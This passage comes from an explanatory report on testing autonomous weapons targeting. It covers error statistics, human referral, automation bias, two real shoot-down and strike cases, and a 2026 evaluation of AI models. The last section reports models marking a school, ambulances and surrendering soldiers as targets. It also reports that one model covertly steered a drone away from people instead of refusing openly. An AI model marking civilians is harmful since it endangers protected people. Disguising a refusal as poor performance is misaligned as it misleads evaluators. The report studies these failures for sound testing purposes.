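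The number of types tested therefore matters most for a claim about new types. If the software reliably catches all four new drones, the owner still can't rule out, by the exact version of the rule, that it would fail on up to 53% of other new types. To rule out failure on more than 10%, the owner would need to test 29 types and the software would have to catch them all. If the owner only wants to estimate the average detection rate to within about ten percentage points, and ρ is 0.2, about 33 types flown five times each would be enough. These numbers also assume that future types will resemble the tested ones about as much as the tested ones resemble each other, and an enemy has a strong incentive to build types that don't.

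### The chance of meeting something new

An owner would also like to know how often the system will meet a kind of object that nobody has recorded. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this while working on German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is:

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ cases observed

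Suppose the station's analysts identify 50 unfamiliar benign tracks: 20 weather balloons, 14 kites, nine crop-sprayers of a new make, four survey drones, an airship, a gyrocopter and a hot-air balloon. Three kinds appear once, so the estimate is 3/50, or 6%.

This works because the next track is in much the same position as each of the 50 already in the log. Three of those, the airship, the gyrocopter and the hot-air balloon, were the only ones of their kind, so each would have been new to somebody who had seen the other 49.

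The 6% estimate is very rough because it rests on only three such kinds. It also depends on what the analysts count as a kind. If they had logged the 14 kites as 14 different designs, the estimate would have been 17/50, or 34%. They need to group objects by the features that affect the software, but they may not know which features those are.

The bigger assumption is that the next case comes from the same source as the earlier ones, with the same mix of kinds. That is reasonable for harmless traffic such as kites and balloons, whose owners aren't trying to surprise the station, so the estimate is useful there, but it isn't reasonable for an enemy. If all of the last 50 attacks used one model of drone, the estimate is zero, yet the enemy may be about to switch models because the defenders have learned to stop that one. No log of past attacks can put an upper limit on the chance that an enemy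 will try something new.

### Failures too rare to test for

Some errors are so harmful that even a rate of one in 1,000 is intolerable. Suppose 50,000 of the station's tracks each year are airliners, and the owner wants to show that the system would fire on fewer than one in 10 million. By the rule of three, that takes 30 million airliner tracks without an error, or 600 years of traffic.

Aviation engineers met this problem long before anyone proposed letting software choose targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement that software should have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail about once in 10 billion hours. The two NASA researchers calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see a single failure:

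| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They also considered whether engineers could predict the final failure rate from how quickly earlier bug fixes had improved the software. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to fix 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

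The case for running several separately written programs and taking a vote depends on the programs failing independently. If they do, three programs that each fail once in a million runs should almost never fail together. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. At the power station, three detectors from different suppliers might also share a weakness, particularly if the suppliers trained them on similar recordings.

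That paper shows that testing can't support claims of near-perfection. It concludes that engineers must either settle for a more modest requirement or give up trying to prove the rate by experiment. The requirement it considers is much stricter than anything the station needs for ordinary benign tracks, so the paper doesn't show that testing is useless.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, did similar calculations for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The table shows how far self-driving cars would have to travel to support three claims about their death rate, and how long that would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

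| Claim, with 95% confidence | Miles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than the human one, if no one dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The measured death rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| The death rate is 20% lower than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | about 500 years |

The first figure again comes from the rule of three. The second requires about 96 deaths, because a few events can't give a precise rate. Injuries are more common, so showing that the injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers takes only 3.9 million miles without an injury, or two months of driving.

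Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this kind of calculation to language models, asking how far a run of clean trials should shift the odds between two possible harm rates. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 138 clean trials double the odds in favour of the lower rate, and 458 multiply them by ten. But if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, and the lower is again half of it, even 100,000 clean trials can't double the odds. Below that rate, Kaur wants developers to find another kind of evidence instead of asking for bigger tests.

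### Getting more from fewer cases

Simulation can supply more cases. At a tenth of a second per track, a simulator could run 30 million airliner tracks in 35 days. Butler and Finelli accept that testing faster than real time helps with systems that make few decisions, although someone still has to determine the right answer for each case.

But simulated airliners have to resemble real ones in every way that might make the software fail. If a simulator had left out the transponder fault and radar interference behind the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003, testers could have run millions of flights in it without finding anything wrong. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook recommends extensive simulation alongside "live, virtual, and constructive" testing, which mixes real equipment, people in simulators and fully simulated forces. Testers can then fly some of the simulated cases for real and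 compare the scores, which is a worthwhile check but only covers the cases they fly.

Testers can also concentrate on the cases most likely to go wrong, then weight the results to match ordinary traffic. Suppose they test 500 benign near-twins of attack drones and 500 ordinary novel benign tracks, and the system engages 150 of the first and 24 of the second. The raw false-engagement rate is 17%. If near-twins make up only 1% of novel benign traffic, the weighted rate is

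0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 4.8% = about 5%

Staging the dangerous cases directly can greatly reduce the number of cases needed to test for rare failures. Suppose the system could only ever fire on an airliner that is descending steeply with a dead transponder, and one airliner in 10,000 fits that description. To show that the system fires on fewer than one airliner in 10 million, the testers need to show that it fires on fewer than one in 1,000 of these. That takes 3,000 staged cases instead of 30 million ordinary ones. But this works only if the testers have found every dangerous combination and know how common each one is, and nobody knows that for novel threats.

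Kaur points out that a test's value depends on how differently good and bad systems respond to it, so a hard test isn't necessarily informative. If an attack beats 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, surviving it once makes the odds that a system is safe nine times as high. If it beats 90% of both, surviving it leaves those odds unchanged. These percentages are illustrative, but the same reasoning applies to the station, where a disguise that no sensor could see through would be a poor choice for comparing bids.

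Bayesian analysis lets the owner include evidence from before the test. In the simplest version, that evidence counts as some number of clean cases. If engineering analysis counts as 2,000, another 1,000 cases without an error lower the 95% bound to 0.1%, but the 2,000 is hard to justify. Even two standard "uninformative" starting points disagree, giving expected error rates of 4.5% and 2.4% after 20 clean cases. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that, because such starting points can conflict, analysts should use all the information they have, and that "it is better to be candid than conservative".

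There are precedents for relying on prior evidence. Sparrow and colleagues note that the armed forces accept systems containing explosives after analysis puts the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in 10 million, though testing couldn't confirm such a figure. But engineers have a much better understanding of how explosives fail than of how a classifier will treat an object it has never seen. If the prior confidence comes from familiar drones, relying on it means assuming what a test on novel ones is supposed to check.

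*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post, defends a Bayesian reworking of Kalra and Paddock's problem that the post's writer co-authored. The writer argues that treating the miles driven as the only evidence is unrealistic, because nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions. But the writer concedes that confidence after a safe period depends heavily on confidence beforehand, and that strong claims remain hard to prove.

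Kalra and Paddock suggest pilot studies, with rules that change as evidence comes in. Self-driving cars have followed roughly this path. In December 2023, Waymo reported that its cars had driven more than 7 million miles with passengers and no human driver, and had 85% fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark. These are the company's own figures, and although a few million miles can be informative about injuries, they couldn't settle how the cars compare with human drivers on deaths.

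Staged use assumes that early mistakes are tolerable and that somebody notices them. If the station's guns are live and the true false-engagement rate is 0.1%, collecting 3,000 novel benign tracks will result in three wrongful engagements on average. Disconnecting the guns prevents these, but at 900 tracks a year the collection takes more than three years. Ten stations could do it in four months, if their traffic is similar enough to pool and varied enough that the same few aircraft don't keep turning up. Any retraining restarts the count, unless the makers can show that the earlier results still apply.

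Measuring the miss rate takes even longer. At 20 novel threats a year, the station would take more than four years to observe the 92 needed to estimate the detection rate to within ten points, and by then the enemy would probably have changed its drones.

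## How should referring a case to a person be scored?

A fair score treats referral as a third action, alongside engaging and not engaging, with its own penalty. A referral is neither a miss nor a wrongful engagement, so without that penalty a system can improve both of its error rates just by referring more cases. But each referral takes some of a person's attention and some of the time left before a threat arrives, and the person may still decide wrongly.

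### When a referral is worth its cost

As before, the penalty is 1 for a false engagement and r for a miss, so a track with probability q of being a threat has an expected penalty of 1 − q if the system engages it and q × r if it holds. Suppose a referral has a penalty of c, whether or not the track is a threat. Referring then has the lowest expected penalty when q is between c/r and 1 − c. If the two errors are equally bad, the system should refer any track with q between c and 1 − c. This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. With c at 0.2, the system refers everything between 20% and 80%. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the system then doesn't have to distinguish a probability of 88% from one of 96%, because both are above 80% and lead to the same action.

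Chow also found that referrals have diminishing returns, and *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) rederives this result for quantum measurements. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the first tracks worth referring are those on which the software is about 50% sure. It would be wrong on half of them, so two referrals prevent one error. When it is 90% sure, preventing one error takes ten referrals.

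This arithmetic assumes that the person never errs. Suppose the person at the fictional power station engages 80% of the threats and 2% of the benign tracks that the system refers. Suppose also that the person's time costs 0.01 per referral, so that 100 referrals are as bad as one false engagement. The cost of referring is then

0.01 + 0.2 × q × r + 0.02 × (1 − q)

At r = 3, the station should refer tracks whose probability q of being a threat is between about 1.2% and 61%. If the person made no mistakes, the range would be 0.3% to 99%. For a track that is 70% likely to be a threat, the expected loss is 0.3 from engaging and 0.44 from referring, because the person would let one threat in five through. Above 61%, the station does better to engage without asking, unless the law or its own rules require a person's consent.

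Software can also learn when to refer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) call learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly*. They train the software on records of a person's decisions, so that it refers the cases that person is likely to judge better than it would. Under Chow's rule, the software refers any case it is likely to get wrong, even if the person is just as likely to get it wrong. The drawback of learning to defer is that nobody has records of how the person judges a novel threat, such as an airframe that has never flown before.

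Both methods depend on good probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which they never are in practice. Small errors rarely matter, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites findings that the rule does badly when the errors are large. Errors can be very large for novel cases. The station's software rates the novel track as 90% likely to be a threat when the true figure is 32%, so it would engage without asking when it should refer the track to a person. The station therefore needs a separate novelty detector that can force a referral whatever the score.

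### Coverage and the errors left behind

Researchers usually use two numbers to describe a system that can refer cases to a person. Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides by itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) formally defines both and notes that referring more cases lowers them. If the station's system referred all 920 novel tracks, its coverage would be 99.1% and its selective risk would be 0.10%, compared with 0.16% when it refers nothing.

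Selective risk is easy to game. Suppose software refers the 10,000 tracks a year it finds hardest, including all 100 threats, and holds fire on the other 90,000, which are mostly airliners. Its coverage is 90% and its selective risk is zero. At the rates above, the person engages 80 of the 100 threats and 198 of the 9,900 benign tracks referred. The present system, without any help, engages 84 threats and 144 benign tracks, so the station would miss more threats and make more wrongful engagements with the new software.

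A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage. Testers rank the cases from the software's most confident decision to its least confident, then calculate the error rate among the first one, the first two, and so on. Suppose the software gets two tracks out of ten wrong. If they are the two it was least sure about, selective risk is zero until coverage passes 80%, then rises to 11% and then 20%. If the software's confidence is useless and it refers tracks at random, the expected risk is 20% at every level.

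The area under the curve is a popular summary, where lower is better, but it can mislead. Suppose the software is most confident in one of the two errors and least confident in the other. Its ranking is then no better or worse than random, yet its area is 0.30, compared with 0.20 for random referral. The area is higher because the confident error makes selective risk 100% at the first point, 50% at the second and 33% at the third. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes dividing the errors among the kept cases by the total number of cases, instead of by the number kept. In this example, the new measure gives 0.11 for both the software and random referral.

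An owner choosing a system shouldn't rely on either area. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), the area under the usual curve estimates how well the system would do if its coverage were picked at random. The station's coverage depends on how many referrals its staff can handle, so only the part of the curve near that coverage matters. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper about identifying molecules, also reports the coverage a system can achieve at a chosen risk, which is closer to what an owner needs.

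Selective risk usually counts a miss and a false engagement as equal, and it leaves out the outcomes of referred cases. A better score counts misses and false engagements across all cases, whether the system or a person made the final decision, and adds a penalty for referrals. Testers should also report the referral rates for threats and benign cases separately.

### Referring the station's novel tracks

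If the station's system recognised all 920 novel tracks and referred them, the person would stop 16 of the 20 threats and engage 18 of the 900 benign tracks. The system on its own would stop eight threats and engage 45 benign tracks. Referral would therefore greatly reduce both errors, with about two and a half referrals a day.

If the system recognises only half of the novel threats and half of the novel benign tracks, the person handles those and the software decides the rest as before. The person stops eight threats and makes nine false engagements, and the software stops four threats and makes 22.5 false engagements. Together they stop 12 threats and make about 32 false engagements.

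A novelty detector also flags some familiar tracks by mistake. Referring just 1% of familiar tracks adds about 990 referrals a year, more than the number of novel tracks. These referrals take up the person's time and can also add false engagements. The software engages only 0.1% of familiar benign tracks, so if the person engages 2% of those too, false engagements among the extra referrals rise from one to 20.

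| Arrangement | Referrals | Novel threats engaged | Novel benign tracks engaged | All benign tracks engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No referral | 0 | 8 | 45 | 144 |
| All novel tracks referred | 920 | 16 | 18 | 117 |
| Half of novel tracks referred | 460 | 12 | 32 | 131 |
| Half of novel and 1% of familiar tracks referred | 1,450 | 12 | 32 | 149 |

In the last row the station makes more false engagements than it did without a person. It also stops about four more threats, so the arrangement may still be worth having, but a report that covered only novel tracks would leave out the extra false engagements. A person would probably recognise an airliner more reliably than a strange new drone, in which case 2% is too high. The testers have to measure the person's error rates on both kinds of track to find out.

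### Whether the person's judgement is independent and timely

The 80% and 2% figures hold only if the person answers early enough for an interceptor to reach the drone. If the person answers in time for only half of the threats, and the system waits to fire until it gets an answer, the station stops eight novel threats, no more than the software stops alone. If the system instead engages whenever nobody answers, delays lead to false engagements. A person has plenty of time to answer two or three referrals a day but not 50 in ten minutes, so the test has to include a mass attack. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, cite reports that some Israeli soldiers in Gaza had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000.

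The figures also assume that the person judges each track independently. If the screen shows the software's verdict and the person accepts it half the time without looking further, the result is again 12 threats and about 32 false engagements, as if the system had recognised only half of the novel tracks. Half the benefit is lost, even though a person has formally approved every decision.

Psychologists call this kind of deference automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave volunteers a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. The instruments showed both groups the same information. When the aid failed to flag an event, the people using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people without one.

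Professionals are also susceptible to automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct but only 46% when it was wrong. The figures for inexperienced radiologists were 80% and 20%. The researchers planted the wrong suggestions, so these results show how strongly advice can influence people, but not how often it does so in a clinic.

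People vary in how much they defer to AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft, some with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to over-trust it, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public at a computer. Air-defence crews have training and orders that might make them more or less deferential, and the Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust their system.

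People also miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Some of those misses may have been slips, since Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer. But the effect has also appeared in real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a clinic's normal workload over several months, so that cancers stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same 100 mammograms in one block, where half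 the cases were cancers.

At the power station, threats make up about 2% of the referred novel tracks, and about 1% if the system also refers 990 familiar ones. If the 80% detection rate came from a test in which half the cases were threats, it is probably too high. If misses rose by 23 percentage points, as they did in Wolfe's experiment, the rate would fall to 57%, and the person would stop 11 novel threats instead of 16.

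Because weapons are rare in real bags, airport security services project fictional ones into the X-ray images, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss. The station could do the same with fictional drones, but only if a fake appearing next to an airliner can't lead anyone to fire at the airliner. To measure how much the person defers to the software, testers can have the person record a judgement on some cases before seeing the software's verdict. They can then report how many of the software's errors the person corrects and how many of its correct decisions the person overturns.

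### The Gettysburg shoot-down

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook US Navy jets over the Red Sea for anti-ship missiles and fired two missiles at them. The jets were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing missiles and drones at the cruiser's group. The two crew members of one F/A-18 ejected before the first missile hit, and survived. The second missed another F/A-18 by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

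The Navy published a redacted report of its investigation a year later. In its summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), it blamed too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion in the group. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), the investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology.

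That technology had broken down repeatedly, both the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment and Link 16, the data network that shares aircraft positions. The crew on duty didn't know that the IFF wasn't working, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the investigation at length. A helicopter landing had also reduced radar coverage until shortly before the ship fired. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and that the jets appeared as "unknown" rather than "friendly".

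A label of "unknown" is in effect a referral, because it leaves the decision to people. But those people were relying on the same faulty equipment. If working IFF gets a reply from 99% of friendly aircraft, a missile is about 100 times as likely to be silent as a friendly aircraft. If the IFF is dead, friendly aircraft are silent too, so silence doesn't help distinguish them from missiles. A crew that doesn't know whether its IFF is working will be badly overconfident.

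People were also slow to stop the mistake once it was under way. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but according to Air Force Times the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

Blaming the captain doesn't settle how much the equipment contributed. Navy officials told The War Zone that the IFF software problem affected other ships too, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million fixing deficiencies in Aegis, the ships' combat system. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing*, a study of four earlier cases including the Patriot shoot-downs, argues that investigators often define software failure too narrowly. Software can meet its specification and still lead its users into error, because contractors design it with little input from the people who will operate it. On this view, scoring the shoot-down as a human error and the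 software as sound would misclassify the failure.

The captain had more information than the display gave him. The Washington Times (2025) quotes the report as saying that "multiple data points" should have identified the aircraft as friendly. Better people or better equipment could have prevented the shoot-down. The station's testers can account for both by switching off a transponder receiver or freezing a data feed during some trials without warning the person. The 80% and 2% would then include occasions when the software and the person fail together.

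### The school in Minab

Missiles hit an elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Some other counts exceed 170. Weapons analysts identified fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, an American missile that Iran doesn't have, as Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports. The building stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, but commercial satellite images show walls separating it from the base by 2017 and play markings on the ground in 2018.

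A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the finding isn't binding. The United States hasn't publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon hasn't released its own investigation. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that officials intend to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest.

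Most of what is known about the causes comes from unnamed officials. Those who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said the target database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database. The military entered this site and others into Maven, targeting software from Palantir that combines more than 150 sources of data, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on its AI and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site.

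How much AI contributed remains in dispute. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) describes the role of AI as unclear and quotes a New York Times report from March in which officials blamed "human error in wartime" rather than new technology. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that human error and the technology are hard to separate, because the software shapes what people see before they decide. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it is also unclear whether the command carried out target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence.

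If the officials' account is right, the people expected the software to catch old data, while the software's maker expected the people to catch it. A referral adds no protection in that situation. Three reviewers who each independently catch 80% of wrong entries would let 0.8% through (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three only check that the target matches the database, they will approve every wrong entry in it.

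The strike was a false engagement of a familiar site whose use had changed. The software and the reviewers would both score well on a test that checked only whether the software retrieved the right building and whether the reviewers followed the database. To detect the failure, a test would have to include sites whose use has changed since their last database entry, and score the outcome after both the software and the reviewers have acted.

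### Comparing the combination with people alone

The score should therefore cover the whole arrangement, including the software, data, screen, people and the pace at which they work. Shoker and Dorsey argue the same about military targeting, since a model that does acceptably on a fixed test may behave very differently when people have seconds to act on its output.

The natural comparison is with the same people working without the software. On the station's novel tracks, the software alone stops eight threats and engages 45 benign tracks, while a person alone would stop 16 threats and engage 18 benign tracks. A person who sees the software's verdict and accepts it half the time stops 12 threats and engages 32 benign tracks. This is better than the software alone but worse than the person alone, so showing the verdict does harm. The software may still be useful for sorting the other 99,080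 tracks, about 270 a day. In a fair baseline, people have the hours, training and equipment they would really have without the software, rather than unlimited time to study each track.

People's record of identifying targets isn't good enough to assume that referring a case to them is safe. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, reported in 2018 that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. The figure is a share of casualties, not decisions, so it can't be compared with a machine's error rate, but it does show that having a person approve each shot isn't enough to protect civilians. Lewis found more promise in checks made well before the shot, such as studying normal civilian activity in an area. Civilian casualties fell after international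 forces in Afghanistan adopted such measures, apparently without making their missions less effective.

Some targeting experts hope that automatic comparison with public maps would flag a site like the school for human review, according to The Decoder. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some. The strongest argument for automation is that a computer can recheck thousands of old entries that analysts don't have time to open.

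Shoker and Dorsey call the public evidence that AI reduces civilian casualties poor and contested. They discuss a Pentagon claim that, in an Army exercise, new tools cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97%. Nobody has independently verified the figure, and it measures speed, not whether the information was right.

Speed also complicates the comparison. Suppose software halves the share of strikes that hit civilians by mistake but lets a commander strike four times as many targets. Twice as many strikes would then hit civilians by mistake. The extra strikes might shorten the war, or they might only hit targets of little value. A comparison with people working alone should therefore report both the rate of wrongful strikes and their total over a whole campaign, along with what the extra strikes achieved.

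Armed forces could run a trial using old files on targets whose true nature is now known. An outsider would add sites that had changed use, and then two groups of analysts would work through the files at wartime pace, one with the software and one without it. Shoker and Dorsey want governments to prove before deployment that such systems can operate within the law, instead of waiting for evidence of harm. A trial like this could supply part of that proof.

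## What have recent tests of AI models shown?

General-purpose AI models will often mark military targets in a picture when asked, though they were not built for targeting. Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov tested this for Vals AI, a San Francisco firm that evaluates such models. Their report, *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (17 November 2026), concludes that the models usually complied and often targeted civilians. Most of the figures measure how willing the models were to answer, although some headlines treated them as error rates.

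### Three tests of 14 models

The tests covered 14 models from eight companies. The models included Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2 from Anthropic; GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI; Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon from Google; and Grok 4.7, Muse Wonder, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Inkling 2 Small. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian news report, describes the tests in the most detail.

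For the first test, the researchers built a virtual battlefield set in eastern Ukraine and took nearly 200 views of it from attack, bomber and reconnaissance drones. They used an image model to make the scenes realistic and added some real drone footage from the war. They then asked each model to mark the military targets and counted how often it marked at least one.

In the second test, models had to say whether a person was visible in a drone picture. Each time a model said yes, the next picture showed the same place after an air strike, with craters and people lying still. This went on for more than 30 rounds.

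The third test used real satellite photographs of Minab, the Iranian city where American missiles hit a school in February. The photographs were from 2024 and 2025, and one shows a playground with children. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, a model could answer with boxes or coordinates. The researchers counted the school as marked if a box covered the building or a point fell inside its outline.

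These are the results for six of the models under plain requests:

| Model | Drone pictures: marked at least one target | Satellite pictures: marked the school |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 41% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 79% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 0% |

NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that each model had 32 trials on the satellite pictures, so the 69% for Opus 5.5 is 22 out of 32. Results changed considerably depending on how the researchers presented the task, and when they presented it another way, OpenAI's models marked the school too.

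Press accounts seem to disagree about how often the models refused. Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, reports that about half the models identified targets as soon as they were asked. Jaff and Ozerov call refusals rare. But CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models mostly refused or returned an empty list. The accounts probably differ partly because some people would count an empty list as a refusal and others wouldn't.

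The coverage also gives a refusal rate of about 90% for Opus 5.5. This doesn't contradict the finding that the model marked targets in 71% of its responses, because the two figures come from different tests. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* attributes the 90% to a single test sequence, and CNews says it comes from the test with pictures of air strikes.

### Refusing and recognising

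A model that refuses every request never marks a school, but it also misses every tank. The power station's policy of holding on everything has the same flaw. So OpenAI's zeros for the school don't show that its models could distinguish a school from a barracks, because the models might have refused to mark anything.

It helps to separate two steps. Suppose a model answers a share a of requests. When it does answer, it marks a share D of the real military sites and a share F of the civilian ones. Over all requests, then:

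- detection rate = a × D
- false-marking rate = a × F

If refusals have nothing to do with what is in the picture, they shrink both rates by the same proportion, so D/F, the strength of a mark as evidence, stays exactly where it was. Here are three fictional models looking at a barracks and a school next door:

| | Answers | Marks barracks, if it answers | Marks school, if it answers | Barracks marked overall | School marked overall |
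|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 90% | 75% | 83% | 69% |
| Model B | 5% | 90% | 75% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| Model C | 92% | 90% | 5% | 83% | 4.6% |

Model B behaves like Model A, except that it often refuses. Only Model C can tell the two buildings apart, with a D/F of 18 compared with 1.2 for the others. But B and C would score almost the same on a test that counted only marks on the school, because each would mark it once or twice in 32 trials.

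Scorers should also count an empty list separately from a refusal. An empty list is an answer that the picture contains no targets, and it can be right or wrong. A refusal leaves the case undecided, so it counts as a referral if someone is there to take over the case and as a miss if no one is.

Vals AI mainly wanted to know whether strangers, including armed groups, could use commercial models this way, and for that purpose refusing is the correct behaviour. A model that refuses everything deserves full marks for resisting misuse but none for recognition. It is a mistake to use either score as evidence about the other.

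The same confusion affects comparisons over time. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of its responses to satellite pictures, according to NDTV. Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Over roughly the same period, Grok's rate fell from 44% to 13%. Jaff and Ozerov link Opus's rise to the constitution, a document setting out how Claude should behave, which Anthropic rewrote in January 2026. They point out that the new version lacks the old one's emphasis on peacefulness. Their explanation is possible, but the two models must differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. The changes in these rates also don't show that Opus got worse at telling targets from civilians, or that Grok got better.

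### What counts as a mark

The drone figures are hard to interpret even for models that nearly always answered. The pictures contained civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers, but some also contained legitimate targets. A response with at least one mark could be entirely right, partly right or entirely wrong, so the 71% for Opus 5.5 is neither a detection rate nor a false-engagement rate.

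Counting whole responses also hides how often a model is wrong about each object. NDTV mentions a scene in which Opus 5.5 drew boxes around 14 civilians. Suppose another model, given the same scene, has an independent 8% chance of marking each civilian. The chance that it marks at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁴, or 69%. A model that marked all 14 in 69% of its responses would get the same score, although it would mark more than eight times as many civilians on average. Counting objects, with separate totals for civilians, medics, surrendering soldiers and real targets, would fix this.

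These examples show that serious errors occur. Several models marked surrendering soldiers as targets, and Albeu reports that some repeatedly marked ambulances and paramedics treating the wounded. The laws of war protect all of them. But the total number of cases is missing, as is the number of real targets the same models found or missed.

The second test measures whether a model stops once its reports appear to be getting people killed. The outputs that Vals AI prints only report a human below, which was true, although NDTV describes the models as continuing to identify civilians as military targets. A model that made no detection errors and never refused would therefore have had the worst possible result. GPT-6 Astra stopped in round 7, GPT-6.1 Sol in round 9 and Opus 5.5 in round 18, while five models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, carried on to the end.

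Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, one of those five, behaved differently in a version of the test that let it steer the drone. After a few rounds, it sent the drone only to places with nobody in them. A tester who scored only detections would record a string of misses and blame the model's ability to spot people, when the actual cause was a disguised refusal. This may be welcome when someone is trying to misuse the system, but it would be alarming in a system meant to find earthquake survivors.

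### Thirty-two trials on one school

The 95% interval for 22 out of 32 is about 51% to 82%. For OpenAI's zero out of 32, it is 0% to about 11%. If the trials were independent, the gap between Opus 5.5, at 22, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 11, would also be unlikely to arise by chance. So Opus 5.5 probably marks this school more often than Kimi does.

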